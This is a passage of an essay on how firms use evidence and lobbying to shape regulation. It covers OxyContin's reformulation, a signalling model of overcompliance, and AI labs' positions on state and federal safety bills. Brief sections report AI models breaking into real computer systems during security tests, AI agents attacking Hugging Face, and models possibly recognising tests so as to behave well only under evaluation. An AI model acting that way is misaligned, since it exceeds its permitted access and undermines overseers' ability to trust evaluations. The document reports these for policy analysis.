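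An invented patient was persuasive because legislators most wanted to know whether people would die without the chemicals. A flammability test can show that treated foam resists a flame longer than untreated foam, but whether families have more time to escape also depends on how fires start and what else burns. Legislators would have needed records of real fires and evidence on how long-term exposure to the chemicals affects health. Citizens for Fire Safety closed after the investigation, and California later changed its furniture standard.

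### Purdue and the original OxyContin

The evidence for Purdue Pharma's new version of OxyContin was much better. OxyContin is a tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. People could get the whole dose at once by crushing the original tablet and swallowing, snorting or injecting it. Purdue therefore added a polymer that becomes hard and plastic-like after heating. The new tablet is difficult to crush and forms a thick gel in water. The FDA approved it in April 2010, and that August Purdue told the agency it had stopped shipping the original.

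Generic makers wanted to know whether they could still copy the original tablet. They can rely on an approved drug's clinical trials instead of repeating them, but not if its maker withdrew the drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Purdue Pharma's *Citizen Petition* (2012) called the original tablet "safe and effective when taken as directed" and, in a footnote to the same sentence, said the company had withdrawn it for safety reasons. Both statements can be true, because the danger arose mainly when people didn't take the drug as directed. But Purdue also argued that the law required only a finding that the company had *intended* the new product to have a better balance of benefits and risks. By that test, a company could block generics without showing that its new version was better.

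Purdue's petition formally asked the FDA to reject any generic copy of the new tablet that released oxycodone faster or more completely than Purdue's own when someone tampered with it. Purdue's product would pass this performance standard by definition. There was a good reason for the standard, since an easily crushed copy would defeat the purpose of the new design. The standard would also have made copying more expensive.

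On April 16, 2013, the FDA announced that it would accept no generic versions of the original OxyContin. One of the original's patents was due to expire that day, as Karst (2013) noted in *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*. Zoler, a medical journalist, put OxyContin's American sales at roughly $2.7 billion in 2012 and reported that the patent on the new version would last until 2025. Drug-industry experts told Slajda (2013), in *FDA's OxyContin Ruling May Spur New Battles Over Generics*, that such a decision amounted to a major patent extension. Generic makers could still try to copy the new tablet, and several had already applied and were challenging its patents.

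The FDA considered more than Purdue's legal argument. Its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) relied on laboratory tests in which the new tablet resisted crushing and dissolving. It also cited a study in which recreational users who snorted both versions liked the new one less. The real-world evidence was weaker, and the agency wrote that studies of actual abuse "suggest, but do not confirm" a reduction in snorting and injecting.

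A similar request failed a month later. Endo Pharmaceuticals had introduced a harder-to-crush version of Opana ER, another opioid, and on that basis asked the FDA to block generic versions of the original. Karst reports in *FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons* (2013) that the agency refused. People could still defeat the new tablet by cutting, grinding or chewing it, and some data suggested that it was easier to prepare for injection than the old one. Endo had a similar commercial motive, so the different result probably reflects the evidence. It is a good sign that the FDA judged each product separately.

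### Did the new OxyContin save lives?

A tablet that resists crushing may not reduce deaths, because some users will switch to another drug. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) used a structural-break test to find the month in which the trends in opioid use and heroin deaths each changed abruptly. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue stopped shipping the original tablet. Heroin deaths began to climb in September.

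They also found that heroin deaths rose more where people had previously had greater access to heroin and prescription opioids. Their estimate of the overall effect can be written as:

change in total deaths = change in prescription-opioid deaths + change in heroin deaths ≈ 0

Each prevented opioid death, in other words, was replaced by a heroin death.

Other researchers reached a similar conclusion. A National Bureau of Economic Research paper attributed as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths to the new tablet, according to the Bangor Daily News' *How an abuse deterrent drug created the heroin epidemic* (2017). That figure estimates the tablet's share of the increase in heroin deaths, whereas Evans and colleagues compared the added heroin deaths with the prescription-opioid deaths that the tablet prevented.

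The main difficulty is that governments were restricting opioids in other ways at the same time. In 2010, Florida passed a law against "pill mills," clinics that prescribed painkillers recklessly, and many states were tracking prescriptions. These measures could also have driven people to heroin, especially where it was easy to find. The geographic pattern therefore supports the idea that people switched drugs, but the sharp change within a month of the new tablet's arrival is better evidence that the tablet made them switch. Neither result rules out a slower benefit, such as fewer people becoming addicted.

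In September 2020 the FDA asked an outside panel to review four studies Purdue had conducted since the change. The panel voted 20–7 that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced snorting or injecting, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But members did not think it had reduced the overall risk, because people could still misuse OxyContin by swallowing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) quotes one member, Lewis Nelson of Rutgers University, calling the quality of the evidence "fairly poor".

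| Possible benefit | What the FDA knew in 2013 | What researchers and advisers found later |
|---|---|---|
| Less snorting and injecting | Expected from laboratory tests; unconfirmed in the community | Probably achieved, by a 20–7 vote |
| Fewer overdoses | Not established | Still unclear to FDA staff in 2020 |
| Fewer opioid and heroin deaths combined | Not established | No reduction, according to Evans and colleagues |

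These findings don't settle whether the FDA was right to block generics in 2013. The heroin studies estimate what happened when Purdue voluntarily replaced its tablet in 2010. By 2013 many users had already switched to heroin, and the return of an easily crushed tablet might not have brought them back but could have attracted new users. A study of the 2013 decision would have to compare deaths under the ban with deaths if cheap generics had gone on sale, and the 2010 change gives only indirect evidence for that comparison.

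Five states had required insurers to cover abuse-deterrent opioids, and legislators in 15 others had proposed such laws, according to a Cato Institute research brief by Evans and colleagues. Patients and insurers were therefore paying more for a benefit that researchers had not confirmed.

### How regulators can check a sponsor's evidence

These cases suggest a sponsor's evidence is most useful when someone else can test it. DuPont's support for ending CFC production followed an international scientific panel's report, so governments did not have to trust DuPont about the danger. The safety commission tested SawStop's brake itself. By contrast, the EPA had no adequate comparison of the two weedkillers, and California's senators heard a story that a hospital's records could have disproved.

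Independent testing costs money, but a regulator could charge the sponsor and choose the laboratory. The tests should compare the new product with the one it would replace and with any cheaper alternative. The regulator could also require the sponsor to register each study in advance and submit all of them, so that the sponsor can't show only its best results. Generic makers have a strong reason to look for faults in a case for banning their product, but they will struggle to find them without seeing the data. American pesticide law gives companies ten years of exclusive use of certain studies, which rewards them for doing research. Officials could let rivals examine such studies without letting them use the results to register their own products.

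Companies could also have a duty to report hazards when they find them. A firm that waits until its patent expires would then have to explain why it said nothing while the product was profitable. But if the penalty for delay were too severe, a company that had already waited too long might decide never to report the hazard.

Deciding what to measure is harder. Pounds of weedkiller and resistance to crushing are easy to measure, but they matter only because regulators expect them to affect people's health or the environment. Crush-resistant OxyContin at least partly failed to meet that expectation because users could still swallow the tablets or buy heroin instead. Counting only OxyContin deaths would have missed the harm from heroin. Regulators should therefore ask in advance what people will do instead of using the restricted product, and count the harm from that too.

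Regulators can't always wait for such evidence. Ozone loss takes decades to produce skin cancers, and a government that waited to count them would have acted far too late. Acting on indirect evidence is most justified when the damage would be severe and hard to reverse, and scientists understand well how the product causes it. Indirect evidence deserves less trust when people can easily change their behavior to get around a restriction.

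A temporary rule would have suited OxyContin better. In 2013 the FDA promised to keep reviewing the data but set no end date for its decision. Its panel met more than seven years later, more than halfway from the decision to the new patent's expiry. If the law had allowed it, the agency could have blocked generics for three years and continued the ban only if independent studies showed fewer overdoses from all opioids, including heroin. Purdue would then have had a strong reason to help produce that evidence quickly, but not fairly, so someone else should have run the studies.

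## Would an AI lab with a safety advantage ask for a mandate?

Regulators have good reason to distrust a sponsor's studies, but they may give more weight to what a firm does at its own expense. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, worked out when a firm would exceed the current rules to bring on stricter ones, the reverse of the ratchet effect, in which firms hold back to avoid stricter targets.

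### Exceeding the rules to get stricter ones

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm can use a dirty technology or a clean one that may cost more. The firms know what the clean technology costs, but the government knows only that it could be cheap or expensive. Either way, one firm (the leader) can use it more cheaply than its rival. In the first period, the leader decides whether to adopt the clean technology voluntarily. The government sees this choice and then decides whether to require both firms to use the clean technology in the second period.

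Denicolò shows that the leader will exceed the rules only under these conditions:

- The leader profits from the mandate whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive.
- The mandate benefits the public only if the technology is cheap.
- The government is pessimistic enough that it would not regulate without new information.
- The leader cares enough about its profits after the mandate.

Because of the first condition, the leader can't simply announce that compliance is cheap. It would say so in either case, so the government would learn nothing. Adopting the technology is more convincing because it costs the leader more when the technology is expensive, and meanwhile its rival goes on using the dirty one. The leader's gain is:

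gain = z × δ × (profit under the mandate − profit now) − (profit now − profit while complying alone)

Here z is the probability that the government responds with a mandate, and δ is the weight of the later period relative to the first. δ is high when the mandate will last a long time.

In Denicolò's numerical example, demand is P = 1 − Q and the dirty technology costs nothing. The clean one costs the leader either nothing or 0.125 a unit, and it costs the rival 0.25 more. The table scales profits so that each firm earns 100 under the current rules.

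| | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit while it complies alone | 100 | 56 |
| Leader's profit under the mandate | 156 | 127 |
| Rival's profit under the mandate | 25 | 14 |

A leader with expensive technology gives up 44 in the first period by bluffing and gains 27 in each later period of the same length, so bluffing is worthwhile only if δ is above 1.65. Below that level, only a leader with cheap technology exceeds the rules, so the government can treat exceeding them as a reliable sign that the technology is cheap.

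Above that level, the government can impose a mandate that does more harm than good. Suppose the dirty technology does harm of 0.2 a unit, the government initially sees a 20 percent chance that the clean technology is cheap, and δ is 3. On the same scale, society's total benefit is 280 without the mandate, 334 with it if the technology is cheap, and 253 with it if the technology is expensive. In the equilibrium Denicolò considers most reasonable, a leader with expensive technology bluffs about half the time. The government can't tell a bluff from the truth, and it imposes the mandate about 55 percent of the time after it sees the leader comply. Two-thirds of these mandates leave society worse off.

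In a second version of the model, an established firm needs no technical lead. It adopts the clean technology to prompt a mandate that would make entry unprofitable for a newcomer. In *Frontrunners and Laggards*, Urpelainen also models firms that act early to prompt regulation and raise barriers to entry. He finds that the public can still gain, because the regulator gets a better estimate of what compliance costs.

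Denicolò's best real example is the oil company ARCO, which developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its standards on the fuel. The refiners' trade association opposed the rules. Denicolò also cites DuPont, but that case fits less well because DuPont asked for a cap on CFCs before it had a substitute on the market, so it had little to demonstrate.

### Do labs' voluntary frameworks fit the model?

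Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. The frameworks describe dangerous abilities that an AI system might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place by the time it does. No American law required them at first, but in 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Voluntary action therefore came before regulation, as the model predicts.

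Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar strategy, which he calls a "race to the top." In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that by showing how to build AI responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry."

However, a framework is a much weaker signal than a cleaner gasoline. California could test ARCO's fuel, but a framework is largely a set of promises, which a careless company can write almost as easily as a careful one. A company can also revise its framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic at the advocacy group Encode, says the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

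Denicolò's model allows for such a retreat, since the leader goes back to the dirty technology if the government doesn't impose a mandate. But ordinary competition explains the retreat equally well. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much.

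Economists also argue that firms adopt voluntary safety measures to head off regulation. A firm's lobbying is the best way to tell which explanation fits. A firm trying to avoid regulation would prefer no rule, while a firm in Denicolò's model welcomes the rule and may campaign for it. AI labs have lobbied both for and against safety rules.

Anthropic's use of outside evaluators is closer to the model. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. This puts Anthropic at risk, because evaluators may learn secrets that would help competitors. It also lets the company show officials that such access is workable.

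The signal is still hard for outsiders to read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to lab employees, and that Anthropic can revoke its access. If Congress mandated this arrangement, it would have to decide who chooses the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

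### Does any lab have a safety advantage?

The best-known methods for making models behave well give no lab much of an advantage, because their inventors published them. OpenAI described how to train models on human ratings of their answers, and Anthropic described how to train them with a written set of principles. Rivals can copy the general methods, though they may lack the data, computing power or experience to apply them as well. In Puller's model, such spillovers discourage firms from innovating.

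A lab could instead have an advantage it keeps secret, but officials would struggle to verify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how indirect the evidence is. The report considers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It first argues that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, then addresses how likely hidden misalignment is and whether safeguards would catch it. The report also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behavior during tests less reassuring.

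Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They based this fairly brief review on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

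A lab whose models are safer only because they are less capable has no safety technology to sell to its rivals under a mandate. If regulators set a maximum level of risk, a weaker model could meet it without better safeguards. The most capable developer might find the standard hardest to meet, and a lab would lose any advantage that came from limited capability as its models improved.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's previous report, finding that the section on AI systems automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. These reviews show that a regulator could not yet rely on such reports to rank companies by safety. They don't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, and may even reflect its willingness to allow outside review.

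Filters that block help with biological weapons are a better candidate for a safety advantage. Amodei says that Anthropic's are very strong and commercially costly, since a strict filter can also block legitimate customers. A rule requiring equally strict filters would impose that cost on competitors. But other leading labs have such filters too. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filtering that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A regulator would therefore need more evidence than a company's own description of its filter.

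Accident records don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity, and later found the fourth among relevant records that search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

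Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team and was about to join METR, thought luck was part of why Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A few rare incidents are too small a sample for ranking companies, and a company that searches harder will find more of its own failures. A company that can search 481 million records could have an advantage if a law required such searches, but that ability depends more on money and computing power than on a better way to make models safe.

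### What an AI counterpart of the CFC substitute would need

DuPont could offer a refrigerant that did the same job as CFCs with much less damage to the ozone layer. For a lab to offer something comparable, several things would have to change:

- Researchers would need a safety test that predicts harm in actual use and that a model can't pass by recognizing it as a test.
- A method would have to pass the test by a clear margin over existing ones, and go on working as models become more capable.
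- Models made with it would have to remain nearly as useful and affordable as other models, so that customers would accept them.
- The inventor would need patents, secrets or expertise that kept rivals from copying the method cheaply, but could still sell or license it to them.
- The government would have to be willing to restrict models that failed the test.

A lab that met only the first three conditions would have a discovery the public needs but little reason to lobby for a mandate, because its rivals could adopt the method for free. It might still publish the method and ask for a mandate out of concern for safety. Patents would give it a stronger motive but also create the problem that SawStop's rivals faced.

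Labs without a safety technology of their own can still gain from rules about testing, reporting and audits. These rules favor companies that already have the staff and procedures to comply, and a single federal law can be cheaper to follow than many state laws. Labs' discussions with legislators have mostly been about rules of this kind.

### What OpenAI asked for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licenses. He also recommended safety standards and independent audits. OpenAI already tested its models before release and had let outsiders examine GPT-4, so it met part of what he proposed, though it did not operate under anything like a license. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, proposed licensing that same month, including for data centers that run the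 most capable models, and it owned data centers of that kind.

A licensing requirement could have protected OpenAI, which then had the leading model, by slowing the companies trying to catch up. It could also have let the government stop OpenAI's own products, a large risk to take for market share. Altman's testimony therefore fits both sincere concern and a hope of profiting from reduced competition.

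OpenAI was less welcoming when governments wrote specific rules. In a 2022 paper for European officials, it argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that would have brought stricter duties under the European Union's AI Act. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that under the bill, large labs would mostly have to do the testing they had already promised.

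If Wiener was right, OpenAI opposed a duty it largely met. It may have done so because a company can revise a voluntary plan when it becomes inconvenient, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. While California was considering SB 53, OpenAI proposed that the state accept a developer's federal or European commitments instead of requiring it to comply with state rules. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

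In September 2026, OpenAI moved back toward its 2023 position by asking Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment for itself and its closest rivals. By then, California law required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the Hugging Face attack had made some federal action more likely. A company that expects regulation has a reason to ask for a version it can accept, as DuPont did in 1986.

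### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. The company objected to letting the state enforce detailed safety requirements before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new state agency for frontier models. It preferred that companies write their own safety plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Legislators made many of the changes. In August, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it.

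Anthropic sought a weaker bill that was closer to what it already did. It may have acted out of self-interest, or because it reasonably believed that officials didn't yet know enough to write detailed standards. The amended bill still went further than OpenAI, Google or Meta wanted.

The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. The law's main duties closely matched what Anthropic already did, so it required little new of the company. Anthropic still took a political risk by breaking with the rest of the industry, and President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, soon accused it of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company would have preferred a federal standard and had turned to California because Congress was slow. Amodei later wrote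 that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025 Clark complained that the bill the legislature had passed was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no official position. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the signed law but still asked for a national one. After the changes, a developer that complied with California's law would have had to do little more in New York.

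Anthropic's own draft federal bill is the most revealing document because the company chose the terms itself. Anthropic had given the draft to a few congressional offices, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16, 2026. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would require independent evaluators to check the labs' models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and warn it of an imminent risk within 72 hours. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

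The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

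In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds Anthropic's draft weaker in two important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthropic's draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it made dangerous models harder to block. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does think the draft had better provisions on companies' security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

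Both bills would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Anthropic did not invent this idea, since the June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act already barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group was already objecting that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But Anthropic's version would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

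Anthropic's draft fell short of what safety groups had described a month earlier as their minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organizations had asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI 2026). The draft included mandatory audits but did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for safe models or for the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

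Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended most of the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that Anthropic had taken the damage thresholds from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power as substantial as halting a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. But he conceded that the language overriding such regulation needed revision, and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating labs' ability to shut models down.

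Cimino's point about abuse is serious, because Anthropic had clashed with the administration and could reasonably fear that officials would use a power to block models against it for political reasons. Mowshowitz accepts that danger but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. He argues that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model immediately and defend its decision in court afterward, because a catastrophe may be irreversible.

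The terms of the draft also fit poorly with the theory that Anthropic wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Lenient evaluators and a high bar for blocking are signs of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and they would have helped Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic itself. The override of state law would also have lowered costs for the whole industry.

### Other developers and campaign money

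Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would have had to comply and had not yet published a safety framework. A theory based on compliance costs would not have predicted his support. Musk had warned about AI for years, but he was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, and either could explain his position.

Political donations have favored lighter regulation. The super PAC Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave personally. It wanted a single national policy instead of differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta funded its own committees to support state candidates friendly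 to the industry. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards.

These sums fit the auction model of Salop and colleagues, in which firms that would lose from a rule can outbid its sponsor. The comparison is rough because donors care about more than one law, and an executive's gift may not reflect company policy. Anthropic's donation is still better evidence of its intentions than its public statements, since it paid for a campaign that many of its competitors opposed. The donation doesn't show whether the company hoped to gain from the rules.

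### How the positions compare

| Company and occasion | Position | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Senate testimony, 2023 | Proposed licenses for the most capable models | A new duty, along with testing it already did |
| OpenAI, SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Federal rules in place of state ones |
| Google and Meta, SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | No such state duty |
| Anthropic, SB 1047, 2024 | Qualified support after amendments | A weaker version, closer to its own policy |
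| OpenAI, SB 53, 2025 | Accepted after passage | A weaker version, with federal or European commitments counting as compliance |
| Anthropic, SB 53, 2025 | Supported before passage | A duty it already met; by its own account, also a stronger version |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed the amended law | Duties close to those California already imposed, and a federal law |
| OpenAI, request to Congress, 2026 | Asked for mandatory national rules | Duties it already met in part |
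| Anthropic, draft federal bill, 2026 | Wrote and circulated it | Outside evaluation it already allowed, a high bar for blocking models, and override of state law |

Altman's licensing proposal is the only entry in the table that is a clear request for a substantial new duty, and two years later he argued against requiring approval before release. Anthropic generally accepted more regulation than its competitors did, but mostly regulation that required little change to its own conduct.

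### Have sellers of safety components lobbied for mandates?

Companies that sell watermarks, age checks or audits to AI developers would be the closest match to the makers of airbags and braking sensors. Much less is on record about them than about the labs.

In August 2024 Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported California's AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated images, video and audio. All three belonged to a coalition that develops a technical standard for recording where a file came from. A trade group representing Adobe and Microsoft had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unworkable, and the companies backed it only after amendments. The bill died without a final vote. A mandate would have benefited companies whose products already used the standard, but anyone can adopt the standard without paying a royalty, so these companies had less to gain than SawStop did.

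A clearer example comes from outside AI. In 2019 the British government abandoned a plan to require age checks on pornography websites, and four companies that had built age-check systems challenged the decision in court. They had invested in a market that depended on a rule, as Eaton had with the airbag. They may have been more willing than Eaton to fight in public because they had few established customers to offend.

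OpenAI sought a similar rule for chatbots in January 2026, when it joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure that would require AI companies to estimate their users' ages. OpenAI was introducing its own age-estimation system that month. The measure fits the bootleggers-and-Baptists pattern well because its backers were a respected moral advocate and a company that was about to meet the requirement anyway. It also replaced competing proposals from OpenAI and Common Sense Media, so OpenAI may have been trying to avoid a stricter rule more than to burden its rivals.

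Auditors have an interest in mandatory audits, but two of the most prominent organizations in the field, METR and AVERI, are nonprofits, and AVERI promotes auditing without selling it. Nat Purser of AVERI criticized Anthropic's draft for overriding state laws without creating federal rules that could evolve. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, so a business that hoped to sell easy audits would have had less reason to complain.

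Commercial auditors may become more active now that the government is creating a market for them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Established auditors might then ask for licensing standards that exclude cheaper competitors. Such standards would benefit them commercially and could also prevent the race to the bottom that Bullock fears.

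### Which view does the record fit?

No AI lab has asked the government to require a safety technology that it alone could supply. Altman's licensing proposal and the labs' preference for duties they already met give some support to the view that firms mainly seek protection from rivals. But the largest campaign donations went to opponents of state regulation, and the labs' most consistent request was for federal law to replace state laws, which would help nearly every developer.

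SB 53 is the best evidence that a company's self-interest can help pass a useful rule. Anthropic's endorsement made it harder to argue that the requirements were impossible to meet, much as DuPont's pledge had weakened the industry's case on CFCs. But SB 53 mainly required transparency, and we can't tell whether it would have failed without Anthropic's support.

The record best fits the third view, that firms with safer technology seldom ask for strict mandates and that industry pressure mostly weakens rules. The fit is imperfect because the labs have repeatedly asked for regulation, though they then resisted or softened many of the provisions that would have constrained them. This is partly because no lab has an exclusive safety technology, and a lab without one has little to gain from a strict standard.

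Sincere concern and self-interest often lead to the same conduct. A lab may want competitors to adopt a safety framework because it believes in its own, or because it wants them to bear the same expense. Either motive could lead a company to prefer one federal standard, or to ask for court review of any order to block a model. Anthropic's support for restrictions on chip exports to China is equally ambiguous, because the restrictions also hold back Chinese competitors. Its refusal to sell to Chinese companies is more informative, because Anthropic gives up revenue that its rivals remain free to take.

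The federal bills of December 2026 offer a better test. Hashim and colleagues describe three: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, a requirement similar to one Altman proposed in 2023 and opposed in 2025. A lab that campaigned for this act would accept a serious constraint on its own products without the relief from state law that both OpenAI and Anthropic have sought. The lab could still be acting out of self-interest if it expected approval sooner than its rivals, so its position on who sets the tests, and how, would matter as much as its endorsement.

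## Would AI safety mandates shut out rivals, and would the public accept them?

Critics think the leading labs don't need an exclusive technology to profit from regulation, because ordinary rules on testing and reporting could protect them just as well. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in 2023 by borrowing Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) described, he compared AI regulation to Prohibition. An essay he published that June, which Fudzilla (2023) quotes, predicted a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors. He wanted open-source AI to spread without barriers, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*

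Andreessen also had money at stake, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups. The firm sponsored the podcast. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation that October against the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its models.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, singled out Anthropic, accusing it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Elon Musk, who owned a competing lab, endorsed Sacks. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed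 that his firm owned part of it.

Sacks softened the accusation on a podcast in March 2026. According to the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America, he said Anthropic's motive might be ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors. He still called it regulatory capture, because he thought the rules would create moats "that new entrants will not be able to overcome."

If Anthropic believes its warnings, it is closer to a Baptist than a bootlegger, and Carpenter and Moss would not call its conduct capture without evidence that it meant to profit. But a sincere company can still support a rule that shuts out its rivals, so the accusation then depends on what the rules would do.

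David Sacks and Dario Amodei argued in August 2026 about whether AI safety mandates would shut out rivals. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks expected a federal AI agency to create long queues for testing and approval. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier developers "while *advantaging* smaller competitors." He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or covered only the most advanced models.

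### What the size thresholds exempt

The state laws support Amodei on startups. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed covered companies based on their spending on computing, but the amended law uses a revenue threshold like California's.

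| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company for the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for such models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
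| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 requires the larger companies to follow a published safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller companies above the computing threshold must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to the larger companies.

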